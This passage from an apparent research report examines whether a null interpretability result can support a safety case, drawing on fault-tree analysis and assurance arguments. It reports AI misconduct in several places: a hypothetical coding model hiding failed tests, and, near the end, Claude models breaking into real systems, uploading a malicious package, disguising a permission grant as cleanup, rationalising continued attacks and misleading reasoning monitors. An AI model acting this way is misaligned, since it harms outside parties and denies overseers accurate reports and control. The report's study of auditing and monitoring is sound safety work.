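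One reader objected that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, including any deception circuit. Another reader agreed in principle but pointed out that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address. Nanda replied that something could be hidden even in the supposedly understood part, since features may not mean quite what their labels suggest, and the exact values of their activations can carry extra information. The replacement model used to build attribution graphs is an attempt to run only what researchers can read, and on its own it predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

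Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability as part of a portfolio of methods. The other methods might include reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps that tempt it to misbehave, and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies. Interpretability tends to fail for different reasons from these methods, so a null result from it adds more than another behavioural test would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also treats interpretability as one methodology among many, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among its risks.

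Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even a correct finding may not persuade anyone. Suppose a probe fires in a suspicious way, or researchers decode what looks like deceptive reasoning, but the model has done nothing that people can recognise as wrong. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't be enough to make a company take a costly step such as withdrawing the model. Developers could still be more careful with a model they suspect, or use the detector to study which kinds of training remove the problem. Companies might also commit in advance to act on certain findings.

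Redwood's argument concerns evidence that a model is dangerous, but it applies at least as much to evidence that a model is safe. An auditor who reports that a trace found no deception has no behaviour to point to, so everyone else has to trust the method. Others can sometimes check a positive finding without trusting the method. If tracing leads an auditor to the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, anyone can type in that phrase and see what the model does.

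## How fault-tree analysis treats failure paths it does not contain

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear power stations argued about failure paths missing from their analyses long before AI researchers did. One of their main tools, fault-tree analysis, starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers.

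Fault trees and attribution graphs both work backwards from an outcome, and a path missing from either diagram may still exist. The engineering sources on fault trees do not discuss attribution graphs, so the comparison with tracing is this report's own analogy.

### From the accident down to the parts

The accident under study is called the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could directly cause each of those causes, and so on in small steps. The NASA guide *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a tap with no water. Either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst asks the same question about the next pipe or valve, rather than skipping straight to the water company. The process stops at basic events, which are failures that the analyst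 does not break down further.

Gates connect the events. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it does, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it do.

Ruijters and Stoelinga draw a tree for the failure of a computer while it is in use. The computer has one bus (the connection between its parts), one power supply, two processors and three memory units. It needs only one of the processors and two of the memory units. It fails if the bus fails or if both of its computing units fail, and a computing unit fails if its processor fails, the power supply fails, or at least two memory units fail. Writing + for OR and · for AND,

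failure = B + (C₁ + P + M) · (C₂ + P + M)

Here B is a failure of the bus, C₁ and C₂ are failures of the processors, P is a failure of the power supply, and M means that at least two memory units have failed. Multiplying out and removing redundant terms gives

failure = B + P + M + C₁ · C₂

M stands for three possible pairs of memory units, so there are six minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The table uses invented failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵ each for the bus and the power supply, and 10⁻³ for each processor and memory unit.

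| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bus | 10⁻⁵ |
| Power supply | 10⁻⁵ |
| Both processors | 10⁻⁶ |
| Two memory units (three sets) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the events in a cut set are independent, the probability of the set is the product of their probabilities. Adding the probabilities of the cut sets gives about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the top event. The sum slightly overcounts cases in which two sets occur together, but Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

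Both computing units depend on the power supply, so its failure alone stops the computer, even though the diagram puts it below an AND gate, where the units seem to back each other up.

The tree also shows which working parts are enough to prevent the accident. If the bus, the power supply, one processor and two memory units all work, the computer runs even if every other part fails. There are six such groups of five parts. Engineers call them minimal path sets, but they are unrelated to paths in an attribution graph.

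### What "no path" means in a fault tree

Each of the seven parts can work or fail, which makes 128 combinations. The computer keeps running in 12 of them, for example when one processor and one memory unit have failed. The tree has no path from that combination to the accident, which follows logically from its gates. Nobody has to estimate a detection rate, because a program can check all 128.

The conclusion holds only for the failures in the tree, though. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst judged realistic, not every possible cause of failure. This tree has no event for a software bug or an overheated room, and either could stop the computer while all seven parts were intact. An analyst can prove that no combination of the modelled failures leads to an accident, but cannot rule out accidents from causes outside the tree.

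Software can blur this distinction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a set of programs called SAPHIRE to assess the risks of nuclear plants. According to the *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual* (Russell, Atwood and colleagues, 1993), the program displays the message "The TOP event cannot occur (FALSE)!" if it finds the top event to be false before solving the tree. The program can also simplify a tree by setting to false every basic event whose probability is below a chosen cutoff. Suppose an accident requires two failures, one of which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and the cutoff is 10⁻⁹. By the manual's rules, the program would report that the accident cannot occur, when it is only very unlikely. The NRC kept the message in version 8.

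#### A tree for something that did not happen

The top event of a fault tree can be an absence. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider a line in which water flows from a source through valves A and B to a receiver. If the top event is "no flow to receiver", an OR gate joins three causes, any of which is enough: the source fails, A blocks the flow, or B blocks it. If the top event is unwanted flow, all three components must let water through when they should not, so an AND gate replaces the OR gate.

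The engineers can draw the "no flow" tree because they know which route the water should take and can ask at each point what could have stopped it. A standard attribution graph has no equivalent, because it traces only outputs and features that are active.

The corresponding OR gate for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to refuse would have three inputs, one for each explanation considered earlier: unrecognised harm, inhibition, and a stronger push to comply. But nobody has a complete description of how the model refuses, so there could be a fourth input.

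Redundancy makes such a tree unwieldy. In the earlier invented example, a refusal needed the full contribution of at least ten of forty features, so switching off any 31 would prevent it. The tree would therefore have about 273 million minimal cut sets of 31 events each, and asking which single feature caused the failure would make little sense.

### Many small ways to fail

Large fault trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, so programs usually drop those with a probability below a cutoff, such as 10⁻¹². *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, still treats dropping cut sets as unavoidable for complicated trees.

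The cut sets a program drops as improbable can have a higher combined probability than the ones it keeps. Suppose it drops every set with a probability below 10⁻⁹. If it keeps one set with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and drops 5,000 sets with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, the dropped probabilities add up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, two and a half times the probability of the set it kept. Pruning an attribution graph can cause the same error when a mechanism consists of many weak paths.

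Programs can calculate an upper bound on the probability lost to the cutoff, and if this bound is too high, the analyst lowers the cutoff and solves the tree again. Jung, Yang and Ha (2005), in *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis*, built estimates of the loss into a program for solving large trees. But Weglian points out that the usual way of combining cut sets counts some cases twice. As the analyst includes more sets, the total passes the true value at some point, and there is no way to tell when.

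The completeness score does a similar job for a pruned attribution graph. But a small loss is more reassuring to an engineer, who usually wants the total probability of an accident, than to an auditor looking for one particular mechanism.

A truncated list is also a poor guide to what would happen if something changed. Suppose a valve fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and causes an accident only together with other failures whose joint probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The program drops this cut set because its probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the valve fails, the chance of an accident by this route rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the old list omits it. Weglian therefore warns that analysts may have to solve the tree again to find out how much a part's failure would raise the risk.

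The backup heads in GPT-2 small pose a similar problem, since they contribute much more once the name mover heads are disabled. An auditor who wants to know what a model would do without a safeguard should disable the safeguard and trace the model again, because the existing graph may omit the parts that would take over.

### One cause for several failures

In the computer's tree, the probability that both processors fail is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which assumes that they fail independently. If there is also a probability of 10⁻⁵ that a shared cause, such as a manufacturing flaw, disables both, then

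P(both fail) ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This total is eleven times the original figure. Adding a third processor of the same kind would cut the first term from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, but the total would only fall to about 10⁻⁵, because the flaw would disable the third processor too.

Stamatelatos and colleagues make the same point with three redundant parts. If each part has a 10⁻³ probability of failing and 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the probability of losing all three is about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times higher than if the failures were independent. Their examples of common causes include vibration, contamination, and valves installed backwards and never tested afterwards.

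The handbook's remedy is to add the common cause to the tree as a separate event for any group of identical active parts, such as pumps or motor-operated valves. A cut set of identical parts is a warning sign. If analysts have no good figure for the common cause, they can try several and see how much the result changes.

Searches of a model can share causes of failure too. Suppose two tracing methods each miss 10% of mechanisms. If their misses were independent, using both would leave only 1% undetected. But if both methods use the same prompts, and half of each method's misses are mechanisms that those prompts don't activate, using both would leave about 5.3% undetected. Adding a third method would barely reduce that figure unless it used new prompts.

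An auditor could draw a fault tree for the audit, with the top event "the audit misses a mechanism". An AND gate would join the methods, because the top event requires all of them to miss the mechanism. Below each method, an OR gate would list its possible failures, such as a missing feature, a pruned path or a misleading label. "No prompt activated the mechanism" would appear under every method, just as the power supply appears under both computing units, so it could cause the top event by itself. Fault-tree analysis probably suits the audit better than it suits the model, because the auditors designed the audit and know its steps.

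### Failures nobody put in the tree

Truncation and common causes affect calculations with failures that the analyst has considered, but some failures never enter the tree. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the resulting doubt "completeness uncertainty". The NRC published this guidance on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which are large models of a plant's risks that contain many fault trees.

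Analysts know about some of the failure paths they leave out. A nuclear plant's risk assessment may exclude earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. It may also omit contributions to risk that the analysts believe are negligible, or that nobody has an agreed method for modelling, such as the effects of ageing or of how the plant's organisation works. NASA's handbook advises against modelling human errors of commission, in which someone does something unexpected, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited.

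Drouin and colleagues offer two remedies for a known gap in the model. Analysts can extend the model to cover it, or they can do a bounding analysis, which makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing part and checks whether the risk would still be acceptable. Neither remedy works for an unknown gap, because analysts have nothing specific to model or bound. They leave unknown gaps to other measures, such as safety margins. Drouin and colleagues also list monitoring, feedback and corrective action as ways to deal with incompleteness.

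An extremely low calculated probability can be a sign that the fault tree is incomplete. Stamatelatos and colleagues call results of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" because they generally show only that the analyst has overlooked more likely routes to the accident. They advise checking the tree against records of actual failures.

The error nodes in an attribution graph are mostly like known gaps in a fault tree. Fault trees use a diamond for an event that the analyst has not developed further, sometimes for lack of information. An error node also marks where the explanation stops, and its size is known but its contents are not. A researcher can therefore attempt a bounding analysis by assuming that everything in the error nodes belongs to the mechanism in question, but the bound is useful only if the error nodes' share of the influence is small.

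This bound covers only what the replacement model failed to reproduce on one prompt. A mechanism that the prompt never activated produces no error to measure, so it is more like an unknown gap. For such gaps, the NRC's approach suggests relying on protections that work even if the graph is incomplete.

### Parts that do harm by working

In an ordinary fault tree, if a set of failures causes the accident, adding more failures never prevents it. Ruijters and Stoelinga call such a tree coherent. Some trees also have NOT gates, which turn an event into its opposite, so a further failure can return a failed system to working order. They note that this often indicates a mistake in the model.

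Sometimes, though, a working part really does contribute to an accident. Suppose gas leaks into a room with an automatic electric heater, and the gas explodes if the heater switches on. Let L be the leak and H a failure of the heater. Using a slash for NOT, as SAPHIRE does,

explosion = L · /H

If the leak has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the heater fails 1% of the time, the probability of an explosion is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst could leave out the heater and get 10⁻⁴, which is only slightly too high. But the simpler tree would not show that unplugging the heater prevents the explosion.

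Inhibition in a language model has the same logical form. To simplify, the "can't answer" features are active if the prompt has the dialogue format and the model does not recognise the name. With D for the format and K for a recognised name,

apology = D · /K

A fault tree would include K whether or not the model recognised the name in a particular case, because the analyst draws every modelled cause of the top event, even those that have never occurred. A standard attribution graph, by contrast, leaves out K's effect whenever K silences the features.

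Cut sets are also harder to read when they include working parts. If a list contains both A · B and A · /B, then A alone is enough to cause the failure, since B must either happen or not. But according to the NRC's manual, SAPHIRE does not simplify the two sets to A, so a reader might think that B matters.

A combination can be missing from a list because it is too harmful. Risk assessments often study sequences in which some safety systems fail while others work. In an example from Russell and colleagues, three combinations of events cause the specified systems to fail, but one would also disable a system that is supposed to work in that sequence, so the program removes it from the list. An analyst has to look for it under a different sequence, in which more systems fail. Similarly, a feature that strongly promotes a refusal may be missing from a graph traced from some other word.

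### Where the comparison breaks down

#### A design that someone knows

Analysts derive a fault tree from drawings and descriptions of a system that people designed. They choose the basic events and know what each one means. An attribution graph describes a trained network whose mechanisms nobody designed, and researchers build it using a second network that only approximates the first. They label the features afterwards, and the labels may be wrong.

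A known design also makes gaps easier to notice. Weglian advises analysts to check the cut sets for the symmetry they expect. If a plant has two identical pumps with the same role and only one appears in a certain kind of cut set, the tree probably contains an error. Researchers seldom know enough about a language model to expect a particular symmetry in its graph.

Engineers still have to decide what to include in a fault tree. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) ask whether a telephone system ends at the instrument on the desk, at the socket in the wall, or somewhere in the national network. They also ask how finely to divide the system, since finding out why a telephone doesn't ring doesn't require analysing its molecules. The answers depend on the purpose of the analysis. With attribution graphs, the researcher chooses the prompt and the output, but the dictionary's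 training largely determines how finely the graph divides the model's activity, and that division may not suit the auditor's question.

#### Many scenarios or one

The small computer's tree covers all 128 combinations of working and failed parts. In the tree, a combination that contains no cut set is harmless whenever it occurs. An attribution graph covers only one run of the model. Virtual weights are closer to a fault tree because they hold for every prompt, although they include many accidental connections.

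#### Influence is not probability

The numbers in the two diagrams measure different things. A cut set with a probability of 2% will probably not occur. A path with 2% of the influence on an output was certainly active in the replacement model on that prompt, and the 2% measures only how much it contributed. Truncation therefore drops unlikely events, while pruning drops contributions that did occur. Edge values can also be negative, so they can add up or cancel, unlike probabilities.

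Fault trees also treat each event as either happening or not. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are difficult to model. Partial activity is normal in a language model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer the disguised bomb request, two of the relevant features were only weakly active. A fault tree would have to count each as working or failed, which would hide the weak activity that the researchers were trying to explain.

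## How a safety case can use a result that found nothing

Engineers usually present a fault tree as one piece of evidence in a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee found that fixed lists of precautions encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect. In a safety case, a company instead assesses its own risks, chooses controls and argues that they are adequate. Railways, offshore oil platforms and some medical devices now have safety cases.

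A safety case could also use a tracing study that found no dangerous mechanism as evidence, but it would have to include reasons to trust the negative result.

### The safety argument and the confidence argument

A safety case starts with a claim about a whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues illustrate this in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* with a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. It rests on claims that the risk of each hazard, such as excess insulin, electric shock or infection, is acceptably low. Test results and design analyses support the lowest-level claims.

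This argument assumes that the list of hazards is complete, that the smaller claims add up to the larger one, and that the testers tested the right version of the pump. Hawkins and colleagues deal with doubts about such assumptions in a separate confidence argument. For each link in the safety argument, it contains the grounds for believing the link, the gaps in knowledge about it, and the reasons those gaps are acceptable. They call the gaps assurance deficits. When engineers mix the two arguments, the result tends to ramble and its weak points are easy to overlook.

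An assurance deficit can be acceptable because it is unlikely to hide a problem, or because the rest of the case doesn't depend on it much. For instance, Hawkins and colleagues consider the possibility that the word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. They argue that nobody has reported such faults in the software, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document anyway. The lack of reports is itself a result that found nothing, and it is weak evidence because perhaps nobody looked, but the tests of the pump make that weakness tolerable.

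A safety case can use a tracing study in a similar way. The empty graphs are evidence in the safety argument. The missing features, error nodes and pruned paths that could have hidden a mechanism are assurance deficits, which the confidence argument has to address.

### Reasons the argument might fail

Suppose Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her belief, but the clock would have read two whatever the time was. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, takes this example from Bertrand Russell and adds that, in a safety case, reviewers would fault Alice for not considering that the clock might be broken.

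A defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. Some defeaters contradict the conclusion, while others only show that the evidence doesn't support it. In tracing, a dictionary with no feature for the behaviour under study is a defeater of the second kind, because the trace would show no such feature whether or not the model represented the behaviour.

Rushby asks for an indefeasible justification, which means the analysts must have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that they cannot imagine new evidence that would change their minds. Every defeater that anyone raises needs an answer, and Rushby would keep a record of both the challenges and the answers. Because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, Rushby also wants several reviewers with different points of view to search for defeaters.

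In this scheme, analysts use probability only where a claim rests directly on evidence. They accept the claim once the evidence passes some threshold. Every step above that must be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. A null result can therefore enter the argument only at the lowest level, where analysts decide whether the miss rate is low enough to treat the mechanism as absent. They cannot carry "probably absent" into the deductive steps and still conclude "safe".

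Rushby argues that evidence belongs in a safety case to justify confidence in a claim. This is a reply to officials and journalists, who tend to blame inadequate testing after an embarrassing failure, as if the tests had been meant to find the fault. On this view, a tracing study with a high miss rate is a flaw in the case even if the model turns out not to have the mechanism being sought.

### Arguing from ignorance in real safety cases

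In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues from the University of Virginia and NASA looked for bad reasoning in three published safety cases. Two reviewers read each case. They found 29 fallacies in a case for letting aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, 14 in a preliminary case for the whole of European airspace, and two in a Swiss case for burying radioactive waste in clay. Only four of the 29 were flagged by both reviewers, partly because one of them stopped marking an error that kept recurring, so a search for fallacies can evidently miss things too.

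One reviewer flagged an argument from ignorance in the waste case, but both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound. Greenwell and colleagues' taxonomy of 33 fallacies includes arguing from ignorance, but makes an exception for arguments that cite "a sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence". Their example of the fallacy claims that a system has no further hazards because there is no evidence of any, without mentioning any attempt to find them. A developer who cites a tracing study has at least searched for counter-evidence, but the definition doesn't specify how exhaustive the search must be. For tracing, that depends on the miss rate.

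Another fallacy in the taxonomy, "oversimplification", may be a greater danger for tracing. Greenwell and colleagues use the term for an argument that cites evidence from a model of a system without showing that the model corresponds to the system. Researchers who base an absence claim on an attribution graph commit this fallacy unless they show that the replacement model matches the original in the respects that matter to the claim.

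### One claim and what it rests on

Suppose a company uses a language model as a coding assistant and wants to claim in its safety case that the model has no mechanism for hiding failed tests from users when it works on the company's software.

The evidence is an invented study that traced the model's reports on 2,000 test runs, in many of which a test had failed. Researchers found no path by which the model recognised a failure and then covered it up. To measure how often the study would miss such a path, they had trained 20 copies of the model to hide failures and run the same study on each. It detected 12 of the 20, or 60%, and raised a false alarm on 5% of clean copies. If the company initially put the probability of such a mechanism at 20%, the null result lowers it to 9.5%.

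A case built on this study needs five supporting claims. The table shows what is left if the company can't defend one of them.

| Supporting claim | What the study shows without it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour has a clear definition | No path matched what the researchers had in mind. A model that mentions only the tests that passed might or might not count. |
| The prompts cover the stated use | The mechanism is probably not active on prompts like the ones traced. A manager who demands a clean report by midnight might still trigger it. |
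| The miss rate comes from comparable planted cases | The search found nothing. The right probability could be 1% or still 20%. |
| The graphs are faithful to the original model | The replacement model has no such path on these prompts. The original may have one. |
| Other evidence, which fails in different ways, agrees | The mechanism is less likely than before, but a single unnoticed flaw in the tracing could undo the result. |

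The claims depend on each other. The planted copies went through the whole study, so the measured miss rate already includes mechanisms that unfaithful graphs hid. If the company can't show that the graphs are faithful, it still has some evidence about the original model, as long as the graphs of the planted copies were about equally unfaithful. If it can't defend the miss rate either, it has almost no evidence. A low miss rate is less useful when coverage is poor, because researchers who plant a behaviour that appears on their own prompts will find it but learn little about behaviours that appear on other prompts.

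The miss rate is also the hardest of the five to establish. Finding 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 36% to 81%, which would leave the probability of a mechanism between 5% and 14%. Comparability matters even more. In Szablewski and colleagues' work, more realistic planting cut the investigator's success rate by about three quarters. If the company's detection rate fell in the same proportion, to about 16%, the null result would lower the probability only from 20% to 18%.

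For its other evidence, the company might compare the model's reports with the test logs on a large sample of past work. Suppose the comparison finds no false reports and has the same error rates as the tracing. If the two methods fail independently, the probability drops to 4.2%, but the more misses they share, the closer it stays to 9.5%. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether several lines of argument share an assurance deficit. These two might share one, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass both.

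Even with all five claims in place, the company has shown only that a mechanism is unlikely. If the harm is serious, a 4% to 10% chance that one exists makes it hard to treat its absence as settled. Hawkins and colleagues give four ways to deal with a deficit that is too large: change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of argument, or gather more evidence. Here the easiest is probably a design change, such as adding a simple program that compares every report with the log and blocks false ones.

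### The case for numbers

Rushby gives a formula that explains why engineers want confidence in absence at all. Let a be the probability that a system has no fault of the relevant kind, and q the probability that it fails on any one task if it does have one. The probability of completing n tasks without a failure is

a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. Over a long enough life, almost all the confidence in the system comes from a. Rushby uses this to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft type. They require that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of that type, which no feasible number of test flights could demonstrate. Being 90% confident that the design has no such fault puts a floor under the probability of success. (It isn't enough by itself, since one in ten such types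 would have a fault, so certification also relies on a growing record of flights without failures.)

The formula shows what the tracing study is worth to the company. Suppose the mechanism, if it exists, hides a failed test in one in 1,000 tasks, and the log-checking program blocks 99% of false reports.

| Safeguard | Chance of at least one hidden failure in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
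| Tracing null only | 9.5% |
| Log check only | 1.9% |
| Both | 0.9% |

The log check accounts for most of the reduction in risk, but the null result from tracing still halves the risk that remains. A result too weak to support the claim alone can therefore be useful alongside a safeguard that works even if the mechanism exists.

Numbers can also reveal that a null contributed very little. Rushby advises against judging evidence E by the final probability of the claim C, because that depends on where the analysts started. It is better to compare how probable the evidence is when the claim is true with how probable it is when the claim is false. One of the measures Rushby discusses is

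[P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)] / [P(E if C is true) + P(E if C is false)]

The measure is zero when the evidence doesn't discriminate, and 1 when the evidence could never occur if the claim were false. For a null result, the two probabilities are 1 − f and 1 − d. If the tracing study had a detection rate d of only 0.25, a null result would raise the company's confidence that the mechanism is absent from 80% to 83.5%, and the measure would be just 0.12. With d = 0.6 it would be 0.41, and with d = 0.95 it would be 0.90.

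In one of Rushby's examples, a program passes both testing and formal verification, and analysts then add evidence that the specification is clear enough to test against. The added evidence hardly changes the probability that the program is correct, but it raises the measure from 0.49 to 0.76. Rushby would rather use such figures in experiments that help decide what evidence the standards should require than calculate them in most safety cases.

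### The case against them

Graydon and Holloway, who are more sceptical, reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety case. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and the other six used methods that distinguish disbelieving a claim from being uncertain about it. Proponents usually supported their technique with a single example that had a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. When Graydon and Holloway tried extreme inputs, often in variants of the proponents' own examples, they found implausible results for nine of the twelve.

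Suppose, for example, that the company rates four of its five supporting claims at 0.95, but rates the claim that the prompts cover the stated use at zero because all the prompts came from a different kind of software. The average is 0.76, although the study now provides almost no evidence about the stated use. Multiplying the ratings would give zero in this case, but it would give only 0.77 if all five claims were well supported at 0.95, which is about the same score that averaging gives the flawed case.

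Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. They don't claim that one counterexample proves a technique is worse than unaided judgement, and it doesn't. Their objection is weaker against the 9.5% in the tracing example, because researchers measured the error rates behind it instead of asking experts to rate their confidence. It still applies to the starting figure of 20% and to the judgement that the planted cases are comparable, both of which can be easy to forget when the result looks precise.

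### Safety cases at OpenAI

AI developers began to use the language of safety cases in earnest in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

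In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. The policy relies on several layers of protection, including isolated environments, alignment tests and monitoring. A null result from tracing would fit well in such a policy, because it could lower the estimated risk without being the only reason to think a model safe.

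Outside reviewers may supply some of the challenges that Rushby wants. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

### No attempt at concealment

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, contains a prominent negative finding. It concluded that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in four incidents where Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

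Anthropic lists four methods, and none of them is a dedicated test for concealment:

- Researchers read the models' written reasoning and actions, which was the primary method.
- They paused transcripts and asked the model questions about what it was doing.
- They edited transcripts and ran the model again from that point, to see whether it would act differently.
- They applied two interpretability tools. One describes the model's internal activity in sentences, and the other scores how closely that activity resembles what usually precedes a given word.

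The finding therefore probably rests mainly on reading transcripts. This works well for visible acts, such as deleting a log, because the transcript is a nearly complete record of what the model did. It works less well when an action looks innocent but is meant to conceal something. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes such a case in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model inserted code that gave it a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and described the removal as tidying up. Internal representations of concealment were active, and a tool that puts internal activity into words labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". Someone who read only the transcript could easily have believed the model.

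The strength of the finding also depends on what counts as concealment. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. It acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, there was an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. But the finding for this model is much less secure if concealment includes hiding doubts from the people in charge than if it means hiding the evidence of a break-in.

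The finding is also limited in scope. Anthropic's main analyses concern three of the incidents, since it discovered the fourth later and hasn't studied it as closely. The finding also doesn't cover a separate set of tests in 2026, in which UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The Record quotes the institute as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) deals with those tests.

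#### Searches that missed something

Anthropic's account includes several earlier null results that turned out to be wrong or too broad. Its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality so, in the terms of the worked example, the prompts didn't cover the use.

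Anthropic's first search for incidents also missed one. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access that contained the fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found all four and no others as severe. If the known incidents are treated as planted cases, finding four out of four is still consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. They are also an imperfect sample, because incidents already found may be easier to find than the rest.

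In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and regretted making such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Automated monitors that read the model's reasoning have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors failed to flag what Claude Mythos 5 had done because they accepted its claim that nothing was real. If an auditor reads the reasoning and then cites such a monitor as independent support, both checks rely on the assumption that the reasoning can be trusted.

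Developers can also overstate how much of a safeguard they have tested. Three days after publishing its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Reviewers could easily miss this kind of difference unless the confidence argument states what each test covered.

#### Negative findings from internal activity

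Some negative findings in the September assessment do rest on model internals, though they come from tools that describe activity rather than from attribution graphs. One concerns an unreleased research model that spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly decided they weren't. At one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real, the tools showed signs that it was rationalising its decision to continue. Otherwise, they revealed no evidence in its written reasoning that it was withholding doubts or secretly believed the internet was real.

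The same tools had detected possible unspoken beliefs of this kind in Claude Mythos 5, so they may be able to find such beliefs. That makes the null result more informative than one from an untried tool. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the tools miss such beliefs, and it warns that the tool that writes descriptions can make things up.

A smaller null result in the same study is easier to assess. Researchers asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not attack real targets, yet in 210 of those it continued the task. Ten of the 210 showed stable internal signs of rationalisation. To check that this was not a fluke, the researchers examined answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable signs of rationalisation.

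If the comparison used only the 15 answers left over from the 225, it is weak evidence. Signs that appear in 10 of 210 answers would be missing from all 15 randomly chosen answers about 48% of the time, even if stopping made no difference.
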